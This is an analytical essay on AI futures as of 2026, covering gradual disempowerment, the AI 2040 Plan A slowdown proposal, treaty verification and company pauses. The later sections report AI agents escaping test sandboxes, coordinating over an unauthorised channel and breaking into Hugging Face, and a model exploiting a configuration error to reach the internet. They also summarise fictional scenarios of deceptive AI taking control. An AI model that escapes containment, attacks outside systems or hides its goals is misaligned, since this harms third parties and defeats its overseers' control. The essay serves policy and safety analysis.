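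Their own example suggests that some barriers can fall quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5, the program began choosing the thinking model automatically, and use of such models rose dramatically. Most people had ignored the menu for selecting a model, and a product update removed that obstacle. Retraining a profession or rewriting a law takes much longer, so the average speed of diffusion matters less than which kind of barrier slows adoption for a given task.

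### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that slow change could be dangerous in itself. Markets and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence gives explicit forms of control, such as voting and consumer choice, much of their force. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, institutions lose one of their main reasons to look after people.

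In the economy, a firm that replaces staff with cheaper AI can undercut competitors that keep theirs, so even employers who would prefer human staff have to follow. Managers then hand over decisions as well, because waiting for a person to approve each one is slow. As people earn a smaller share of income, they also account for a smaller share of spending, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

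Wages may rise before they collapse. Suppose AI learns to do nine of the ten tasks in a job. Workers can then concentrate on the tenth, and their time becomes more valuable because that task now limits how much the firm can produce. Once AI learns the tenth task, nobody will pay a worker more than the machine costs. Years of rising pay would therefore be poor evidence that wages would hold up.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Stories, customs and beliefs have so far needed people to pass them on, and those that badly harmed the people who held them tended to spread less well. AI systems can create and circulate ideas among themselves and can also become people's companions. Kulveit and colleagues fear that culture could then evolve in ways that are bad for people, because it would depend less on their survival.

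States are the third case. Governments that live on oil revenue often have less need to bargain with their citizens than governments that tax wages, and AI could have a similar effect. A general strike threatens most of the income of a government that collects 80% of its revenue from workers, but at most 10% of the income of one that collects 90% from AI companies. Rulers also need soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated security forces might not refuse. And if AI drafts and interprets the laws, the laws may become too complicated for ordinary people to challenge.

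Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and shape public opinion. A public that is used to relying on AI will object less when officials rely on it too. A government that depends on AI for revenue and defence will hesitate to restrict it. Every step can be legal and profitable, and none requires an AI to disobey anyone.

A simple formula shows what the argument requires. Let *L* be the first loss of human influence over the economy, and let *g* be the fraction of each loss that returns as a further loss after passing through politics and culture. As long as *g* is below 1,

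total loss = *L* ÷ (1 − *g*)

If *L* is 10% of people's influence, the total loss is 20% when *g* is 0.5 and 100% when *g* is 0.9. Nobody has measured *g*, so *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a plausible mechanism but no reliable estimate of how much influence people would lose.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse. People in their scenario watch society slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance.

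If resistance reverses a fraction *r* of each loss, the denominator in the formula becomes 1 − *g* + *r*. With *g* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.5, a first loss of 10% grows to about 17%, instead of the 100% it would reach without resistance. Adding this one plausible reaction can therefore change the result from a catastrophe to a serious but limited problem.

Jedlička describes several sources of such reactions. People act on what they believe about a technology, true or not, just as a rumour can make depositors empty a sound bank. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise even if bad management was the real cause. Many of them are now skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than the Luddites did. A single worldwide slide also seems unlikely because countries will differ. The European Union has stronger worker protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party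 has tighter control over companies.

His "social singularity" is the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI alone provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before superhuman AI exists. A widely believed prediction of disaster might then prove false because it led people to prevent the disaster.

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives part of an answer, since it expects AI-enhanced security forces to keep a revolution in check. Resistance also works because employers and governments depend on people, and AI would remove that dependence. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers. The government needed thousands of soldiers to suppress the Luddites, and a future government might need none. If this is right, *r* falls as AI improves, and people would have to resist while their work still mattered.

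Jedlička warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves, and he accepts that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He also admits he has not worked out when each mechanism would prevail. His critique gives good reason to doubt that decline would be smooth, but it does not show that resistance would win. His framework allows for backlash, acceptance and revolution, so it could fit almost any outcome.

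### The default in official scenarios

Government forecasters have avoided choosing between these accounts. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) rates five scenarios on six axes, each from 1 to 5. A score of 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than in 2026, and a high score for security means AI stays under control and does less harm. The table gives the scores for four of the scenarios.

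| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

In the fifth scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all intellectual tasks from 2029. The United States and China neglect safety as they race each other, and AI systems with hidden goals gain significant control over critical infrastructure.

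The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have equally capable AI but very different labour markets. In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate remote work as fast as they can, and only half of the people they replace find new jobs. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the effects of AI depend heavily on how people use it, though they might object to the scenarios' general assumption that more capable AI will be more widely adopted.

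Transformation Economy also comes close to gradual disempowerment. Its AI systems mostly do what their operators intend, but people override them less and less and gradually lose influence over decisions. It differs from Kulveit and colleagues' account in two ways. The public resists, with large protests and populist parties that campaign against AI. And the British government becomes poorer instead of more independent of its citizens, because wage taxes fall while most of the profits go abroad. The oil-state comparison works better for a country that can tax the leading AI companies than for one that only buys from them.

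The scenarios assume no new British policy, so that officials can test policies against them, but other countries do react. In Augmented Growth, for example, accidents persuade governments to agree on international safety standards. The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely any scenario is, so readers cannot work out a strategy's expected benefit from the scenarios alone.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide. They think that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI speeds up AI research. The writing group included Kapoor and two researchers who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so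 the wide range reflects disagreement among contributors.

The report describes an "evidence dilemma" much like the one David Collingridge identified. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. The report makes no policy recommendations.

### Capability and adoption in 2026

The measured capability of AI systems has risen quickly. METR, an organisation that tests these systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that leading models can finish about half the time. The Government Office for Science puts this length at about four minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling roughly every three months. The tasks that AI can complete reliably are much shorter. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour,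 up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

If a job has ten steps and an AI system gets each right 90% of the time, it completes the job without a mistake only 35% of the time. This is one reason AI can improve rapidly on tests while work in firms changes slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. They said explicitly that a new breakthrough should not count as evidence against their account, so the METR trend neither refutes nor supports it.

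They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments AI-generated content can be as persuasive as content written by people. This finding does not contradict the prediction about persuasion, because it shows AI matching people, not outperforming them.

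Adoption of AI has been wide but often shallow. ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. This growth weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against claims of rapid diffusion, which cited ChatGPT's slower growth after its first two months. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer, although probably fewer than 10% use it in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

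Businesses have moved more slowly. In 2026 roughly a fifth of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. That figure counts a company that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot the same as one that automates its accounts department. It is consistent with slow diffusion, but it hardly tests the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which concerns a later stage when AI can replace most workers.

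### Young workers

The clearest sign of displacement is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford, used American payroll records to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. In 2025 they reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. Their later updates show a larger gap. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs, and the losses were concentrated where AI replaces tasks instead of assisting with them.

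The economists allowed for shocks that hit whole firms, such as a fall in sales, by comparing workers within the same company. But higher interest rates or a correction after the 2021 hiring boom may have led companies to cut junior programmers in particular, and these effects are harder to rule out. The findings are good evidence that something has changed for young workers, but it is less clear how much of the change AI caused.

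Neither account predicted this specific pattern. A quick effect on one age group counts somewhat against the view that economic change will take decades, though it is compatible with slow change in the labour market as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues expected AI to replace labour, but their argument is about people losing influence, and young programmers can still vote and buy things. If output keeps growing while most people's pay does not, the result may resemble Engels' pause in early industrial Britain more than permanent disempowerment.

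### Unauthorised actions by AI agents

The incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence against the idea that AI is a normal technology. Several leading developers disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had taken unauthorised actions. Some agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Much of this happened during testing or training, before the systems reached ordinary customers.

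Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that risks materialise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But an agent that attacks an outside computer during a test does harm before any customer, professional body or sector regulator could slow it down. The incidents also weaken the case that AI is easy to control, since well-funded specialists failed to control it. External limits might still work, because some of the tests were badly configured and better isolation might have stopped the agents.

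The incidents offer little support for *Gradual Disempowerment* either, since it describes harm from AI that does what its owners want. They offer more support for Jedlička's critique, because they led companies to pause some of their work and politicians to demand new rules, the kind of opposing feedback he had found missing. However, the companies paused while they still relied on human engineers and customers' trust, so the episode does not show whether people could impose such a pause once AI companies needed neither.

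## AI 2040: Plan A and other plans to delay superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects AI companies to stop needing human researchers within a few years. In July 2026 the group published a plan for the United States and China to slow down together before superintelligence arrives. Some critics want a much longer halt, and others see no emergency that would justify slowing down at all.

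### AI 2027 and its two endings

The group had described business as usual in *AI 2027*, a fictional history of the near future published in April 2025. In the story, a leading American company automates AI research during 2027, and progress that would have taken years takes months. China has stolen one of the company's models, so the managers believe their lead is small. Then the staff find evidence that their newest system is deceiving them and pursuing goals of its own.

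The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, a committee of executives and officials keeps using the system for fear of losing to China. The system's successors gain control of the economy and the armed forces, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts the system down, and researchers build safer ones whose reasoning people can read. The resulting superintelligence is obedient, but only a handful of people can give it orders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, compares the second ending to a desperate last-minute throw in American football. That ending was meant to show that survival was possible, not as advice.

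*AI 2027* correctly predicted the rapid spread of AI programming tools in early 2026. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is now the end of 2028. His record so far is a reason to take that date seriously, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards, because nobody has seen machines improve themselves without human researchers.

### A policy tested by a story

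*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, starts from a similar default. In *AI 2040*, its announcement of the plan, the AI Futures Project says superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, and in 2040 with it. It calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". Larsen says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread over perhaps a decade what might otherwise happen in one year.

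*AI 2040: Plan A* describes the consequences of its policies year by year, with more than a dozen supplements on the details. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the scenario's rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The American government makes only good decisions, while everyone else behaves realistically and cheats when it benefits them. Writing out the consequences exposes gaps that a list of policies can miss. For example, if chips pile up during a slowdown, a later race will be faster, so the scenario had to specify where the new data centres would go and who would be able to destroy them.

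Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, complained that readers can't tell which events in Plan A are recommendations and which were included for realism. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks the amount of detail creates a false sense of coherence. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees that events will never follow the plan exactly, but defends the exercise of planning. Larsen also points to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts from the realistic ones.

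Krier's complaint has a basis in arithmetic. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has an 11% chance of coming true, though readers often find a story more believable as it gains detail. The authors themselves put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

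### How the agreement would work

In the scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 to prevent an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. Neither trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat.

They begin with the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, the United States and China, can make them. The governments order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to check the other's factories.

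Next the two countries locate the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a small city, which makes them hard to hide, and sales records help to trace the rest. AI 2040: Plan A estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of them. If the world had 20 million chips, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000, enough for a very large secret data centre. But the declared projects would have about 65 times as many, and their share would grow as factories sent every new chip to a licensed site.

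The governments then move the chips to data centres that the other side can inspect. Inspectors also have to find out what each chip is doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a record of the model they are training and that developers log how they trained it. Inspectors would repeat a random sample of the logged steps and compare the results. If a developer had falsified 1% of the log and inspectors repeated 500 steps, they would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one false entry. Because a computer can repeat a calculation almost exactly, this check could be more precise than nuclear inspectors' measurements of plutonium, which have a margin of error.

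This equipment is not ready, and Alexander expects it to take another one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo estimates that the first devices would cost a few billion dollars and add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. The larger uncertainty is whether the devices would withstand a government with physical access to the building and years to look for weaknesses.

At first the countries stop training new models, though people can keep using existing ones. In the early 2030s training resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek still build the models but must publish their research methods. They do not have to publish the finished models, which terrorists or secret projects could misuse. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* favours this rule because outsiders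 could learn which methods are dangerous and ask for a ban.

In the mid-2030s the countries stop advancing AI once systems match or exceed the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems then work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that they have solved it, governments give AI systems what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Elected leaders still set policy, but an AI system controls the nuclear missiles, for example, and can refuse an order to launch them without cause. Superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander says this timing suits the story and that the systems should wait until 2100 if they need to.

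### An economy that doubles every year

The slowdown would hardly feel slow, because the American economy in the scenario is still growing by about 85% a year by 2032 to 2033. Countries later agree to limit growth to one doubling a year. They enforce this by capping total compute (the chips and processing time used to train and run AI) and letting companies trade shares of it.

The cap is meant to keep the peace. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would grow about ninefold relative to China's within ten years. China might prefer to break the agreement while it could still compete.

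AI systems take most office jobs, and by 2036 to 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid work. A citizens' dividend replaces their wages. It starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for steeply falling prices. That is a 64-fold rise in two years, whereas an economy that doubled every year would grow only fourfold. AI 2040 links the dividend to the production of compute, which helps explain the difference, but the $1.6 million figure is a poor guide to what a person could buy.

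Mowshowitz considers these projections too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work if growth were slower. The limits on AI probably would. If growth were slower because AI replaced fewer workers, fewer people would need the dividend.

More seriously, the plan would bring about much of what Kulveit and colleagues warned against in *Gradual Disempowerment*. When 8% of people work, the government no longer needs most citizens' labour or taxes. Kokotajlo recognises the danger that rulers will see such people as "mouths to feed", and proposes spreading AI among many companies and countries and making its values public. Those measures would make it harder for one company to seize power but would not restore the bargaining power of someone who lives on a state payment.

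### Why the authors would not wait longer

Alexander gives four reasons to end the delay in 2040 even if more time makes AI safer. *AI 2040: Plan A* treats the first as the most pressing.

Treaties tend to break down over time. The agreements that limited American and Russian strategic weapons lasted about three decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, 28% of lasting 25 and 8% of lasting 50. A longer halt allows more research but is also more likely to end in a renewed race.

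The second reason is hidden chips. "AI 2040: Plan A" calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to cause an intelligence explosion, so the agreement should achieve its purpose before then.

Better algorithms and chips also weaken the controls. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a training run that now needs 100,000 chips would need only about 400 after five years. Inspectors can find a building that uses as much power as a city, but they can't search every university basement for a few hundred chips.

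Alexander's last reason, which the main scenario leaves out, is that other dangers continue during the wait, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and mirror life. He thinks this trade-off between state risk and step risk would justify a delay of decades but not centuries.

### Agreements have a clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, economist Li Gan (2026) tries to calculate how long a pause could last. Gan considers a leading country and a rival that both stop improving their AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. The gap between their best systems stays the same, but the later the rival cheats, the more chips it has and the faster it can close the gap.

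Several of his inputs come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and he treats them as illustrative. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The risk of catastrophe during that period is 75%, which a system of outside risk assessments and government limits could cut to 40%. The rival is six months behind.

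If only the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. About four fifths of the rival's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, so it slows as the gap closes and there is less left to copy. But compute doubles every six months, which in Gan's model doubles research capacity every year. A rival that starts cheating two years into a mutual pause therefore has four times the research capacity it had at the start, and needs only 5.7 months to catch up.

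Gan then asks when cheating would pay. Each country values the outcomes as follows.

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other side does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps the agreement while the other side cheats successfully | 0.6 |

A country caught in time gets 1.0, because the other side resumes the race. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay when

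3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p* ≤ 2.5

which means *p* must be at least 32%. When there is less time to catch a cheat, this requires more intensive monitoring. With Gan's assumed prices, the monitoring costs each country

10.34 ÷ months available to respond

Neither country will pay more than 1.5, which is what it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

| Month of the pause | Months the rival needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring |
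|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 in month 18.9, after which the agreement is no longer worth keeping. Halving the price of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and let each other verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

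These dates are not forecasts, because Gan had no evidence for how governments would value the outcomes, and the game uses milder risks than the 75% in his simulation. When he uses the simulated risks, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so deadly that the leader would rather let its rival cheat than resume it, so the threat to resume doesn't deter cheating. With a full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, the agreement fails almost immediately.

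The benefit of a pause also depends on whether the first country to reach the top level can end the danger from the other country's AI. If it can, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the simulated risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, but if it can't, the risk falls only from 99% to 79%.

Gan's more reliable conclusion is that an equal gap does not guarantee an equal amount of time to respond. This is a difficulty for Plan A, which halts for about five years and deliberately helps other countries catch up with the leader. Gan finds that cooperation between equals lasts only 12.4 months if a lead equivalent to 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive. However, the countries in his analysis can respond to cheating only by resuming the race, while Plan A includes a harsher response.

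### Destroying the chips

Under Plan A, America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each country can destroy its rival's. The chips also need regular coded messages from the rival to keep working. If the agreement collapses, both sides lose the compute they have added since it began and return roughly to where they started. AI 2040 calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

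Tom Davidson, who researches AI strategy, doubts that Plan A would work. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the growing stock of chips to firewood stacked inside a city to help people study an approaching fire. The paper projects that compute will grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

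Inspectors would have to notice cheating within hours, and leaders would have to act almost as quickly. Davidson worries most about whether they would act at all. Fear of retaliation discourages attacks under nuclear deterrence, but here it would discourage a country from stopping a cheat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would have to accept losing its own and perhaps the robots and factories behind most of its economy. The chips both countries keep in storage would then leave China with a tenth of America's compute, down from about half.

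Davidson suggests the opposite at first. Governments would ban new chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. That would leave less compute for a sudden race, and governments could still add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. However, software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware, and the resulting systems may be harder to understand. His argument about reversibility is persuasive, and it matches David Collingridge's advice for technologies whose effects nobody yet understands.

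### Plan S and the draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, want to stop much earlier. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which a coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. That limit is roughly a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023. People could keep using present AI systems. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, whereas Plan A requires companies to publish their research. The halt would have no fixed end date and would last until development could continue safely.

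The AI Futures Project treats a general shutdown, which it calls Plan S, as a serious alternative. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the project's view that people should prefer Plan S if they expect an agreement to be stable and doubt that more capable AI would help much with safety. The project prefers Plan A because it thinks even a well-run shutdown could collapse within about a decade.

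Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, disagrees with Plan A about using AI systems to study alignment. He expects people who do this to reach wrong answers and go ahead anyway. He still thinks an attempt at Plan A might produce enough alarming evidence to persuade leaders to shut everything down. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in ten years, so his plan relies heavily on AI systems that nobody has yet proved trustworthy.

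MIRI's Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared a halt with three alternatives in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 report.

| Trajectory | What governments do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Build the means to stop dangerous AI worldwide, then use them | Countries may refuse to join or may cheat |
| US national project | The United States races to build superintelligence and control its spread | Loss of control, war, or unchecked power for a few officials |
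| Light touch | Leave companies largely free | Misuse, loss of control, and late, hurried intervention |
| Threat of sabotage | Each state threatens to disable a rival's project if it gets too far ahead | Governments may misjudge a rival's progress or fail to stop it |

Barnett and Scher prefer the halt. The light-touch path is closest to business as usual, and they doubt it would last once AI became important to national security. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version of the sabotage threat in March 2025. This approach is easier to start because it requires no treaty, but without inspections a government might attack a harmless data centre or overlook a dangerous one.

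### Objections to the controls

One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement argues that limits on data centres achieve little if researchers can publish an algorithm that makes modest hardware dangerous. He would restrict the circulation of research, as governments do with nuclear secrets. An author replies that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge risks. Another participant points out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew the dangerous method, each could secretly use it. Davidson sees a risk in publication, since a country that broke the agreement could immediately use every method that the others had published and banned. Both secrecy and publication could therefore help a country cheat, which is a good argument for keeping the halt short.

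The plan's political assumptions are optimistic. A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement doubts that politicians will connect AI with China as closely as the plan requires, and adds that if they did become that worried, they might nationalise the companies instead. Others doubt that Canadians would accept Chinese data centres built to be easy targets, or that China would sign a deal that preserved an American lead. Mowshowitz replies that crises make unthinkable policies possible, as happened with the lockdowns of 2020. But a crisis does not make governments better at choosing what to do, even though it makes them more willing to act.

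Kokotajlo compares the deal to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the interview excerpts published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he imagines hundreds of officials in constant contact instead of a single treaty. The wartime allies had a common enemy that was already attacking one of them, whereas many officials do not yet believe that superintelligence threatens anyone. Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of steps and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow both countries because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones.

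The technologist Ramez Naam accepts that Plan A is meant to prevent tyranny but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". Governments would monitor chips, training and research, and whoever ran that system could abuse it. Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and other countries check the results, so there is no single world regulator. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks it is less dangerous if a few powers can shut down everyone's compute than if one power can shut down only its enemies' compute. Dividing control among countries reduces the danger that states pose to each other more than the danger they pose to their own citizens, because an outside inspector can see what a government trains but may have no interest in how it treats its citizens.

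Davidson worries that Plan A would help China catch up, and that if the plan then collapsed, China might be in a better position to win the race. He still expects the plan to reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it increases the risk of Chinese domination.

### Critics who doubt the emergency

Many opponents reject the forecast of what would happen by default. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he hardly knows where to begin, and does not believe superintelligence would bring near-unlimited power. Naam thinks diminishing returns make runaway software improvement unlikely. He says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff and of systems that could escape control and might want to harm people. These critics largely agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will spread slowly enough for existing institutions to adapt.

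If they are right, the plan would add little safety despite its drawbacks. Alexander, speaking for himself, answers that the slower world under the plan would have triple-digit growth and cures for cancer by 2035, and would be richer than the fast world its opponents imagine. But this assumes that the forecast behind the plan is right. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objects that if AI is a normal technology, slowing it would only delay useful inventions. Alexander says that in that case he would be wrong about everything and none of it would matter much. He dismisses the objection too quickly, because people would wait longer for medicines and governments would keep the inspection powers they had acquired.

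Anthropic announced a powerful model called Mythos in 2026, and the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asked what anyone could have learned in 2023 about making it safe. Larsen replied that Plan A would continue development until AI reaches expert level and pause then, when researchers would have something relevant to study. Tabarrok's question is therefore harder for supporters of Plan S to answer, because they want to stop before such systems exist.

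Under the simple test for strategies, the value of Plan A depends heavily on the default risk. 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan. If the default risk is 75%, the plan lowers it by about 60 percentage points. Davidson considers a case in which the default risk is only 10%, because a shortage of compute would prevent an intelligence explosion. The chips that accumulate under the plan could then enable the explosion it was meant to prevent. Someone who accepts the 10% figure might also put the risk under Plan A below 15%, but the plan could then lower the risk by at most 10 points.

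Buterin does not know which world he is living in, so he suggests that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic, that would make a slowdown acceptable. Mowshowitz asks who would make such an agreement and keep it, since developers have already crossed several supposed red lines. A government that waits for a warning sign before ordering verification equipment may also receive it too late, if the equipment takes one or two years to develop and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Developing the equipment early would cost far less than a slowdown and would not commit anyone to one.

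## The attempts of 2026 to slow frontier AI

Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would agree on a slowdown and enforce it. In 2026 the pressure to slow down came instead from people inside the AI companies, and President Trump rejected it. By early December OpenAI and Anthropic had paused or postponed parts of their work for a few weeks at a time. No American law or treaty limited how fast anyone could develop frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.

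### A request for tools

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They reasoned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody understood or controlled the results. Society might then need to buy time, but no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together did not exist.

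The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their personal comments show that they wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow a deadly race. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, thought the statement would help people recognise a possible need for coordination, and he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Both could sign a request for tools, but fewer people would probably have signed a request for an immediate slowdown.

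### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI had already had to slow down after AI agents it was testing escaped from an isolated environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to an investigation by the testing organisation METR, summarised in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the attack.

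OpenAI stopped the research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. It reported that the new security standards brought great cost and delays to its research. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and it restarted on 28 August, according to the later post *Path to Astra*.

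The two-week training pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

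OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of agents tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted environments and found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Around the same time, it dropped plans to release the successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reportedly because the new model had done worse in safety tests.

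### Amodei's three steps

Between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

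He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they could check whether it followed its own safety rules. Resident supervisors sometimes play a similar role at banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where such cooperation might be legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed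 itself only to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

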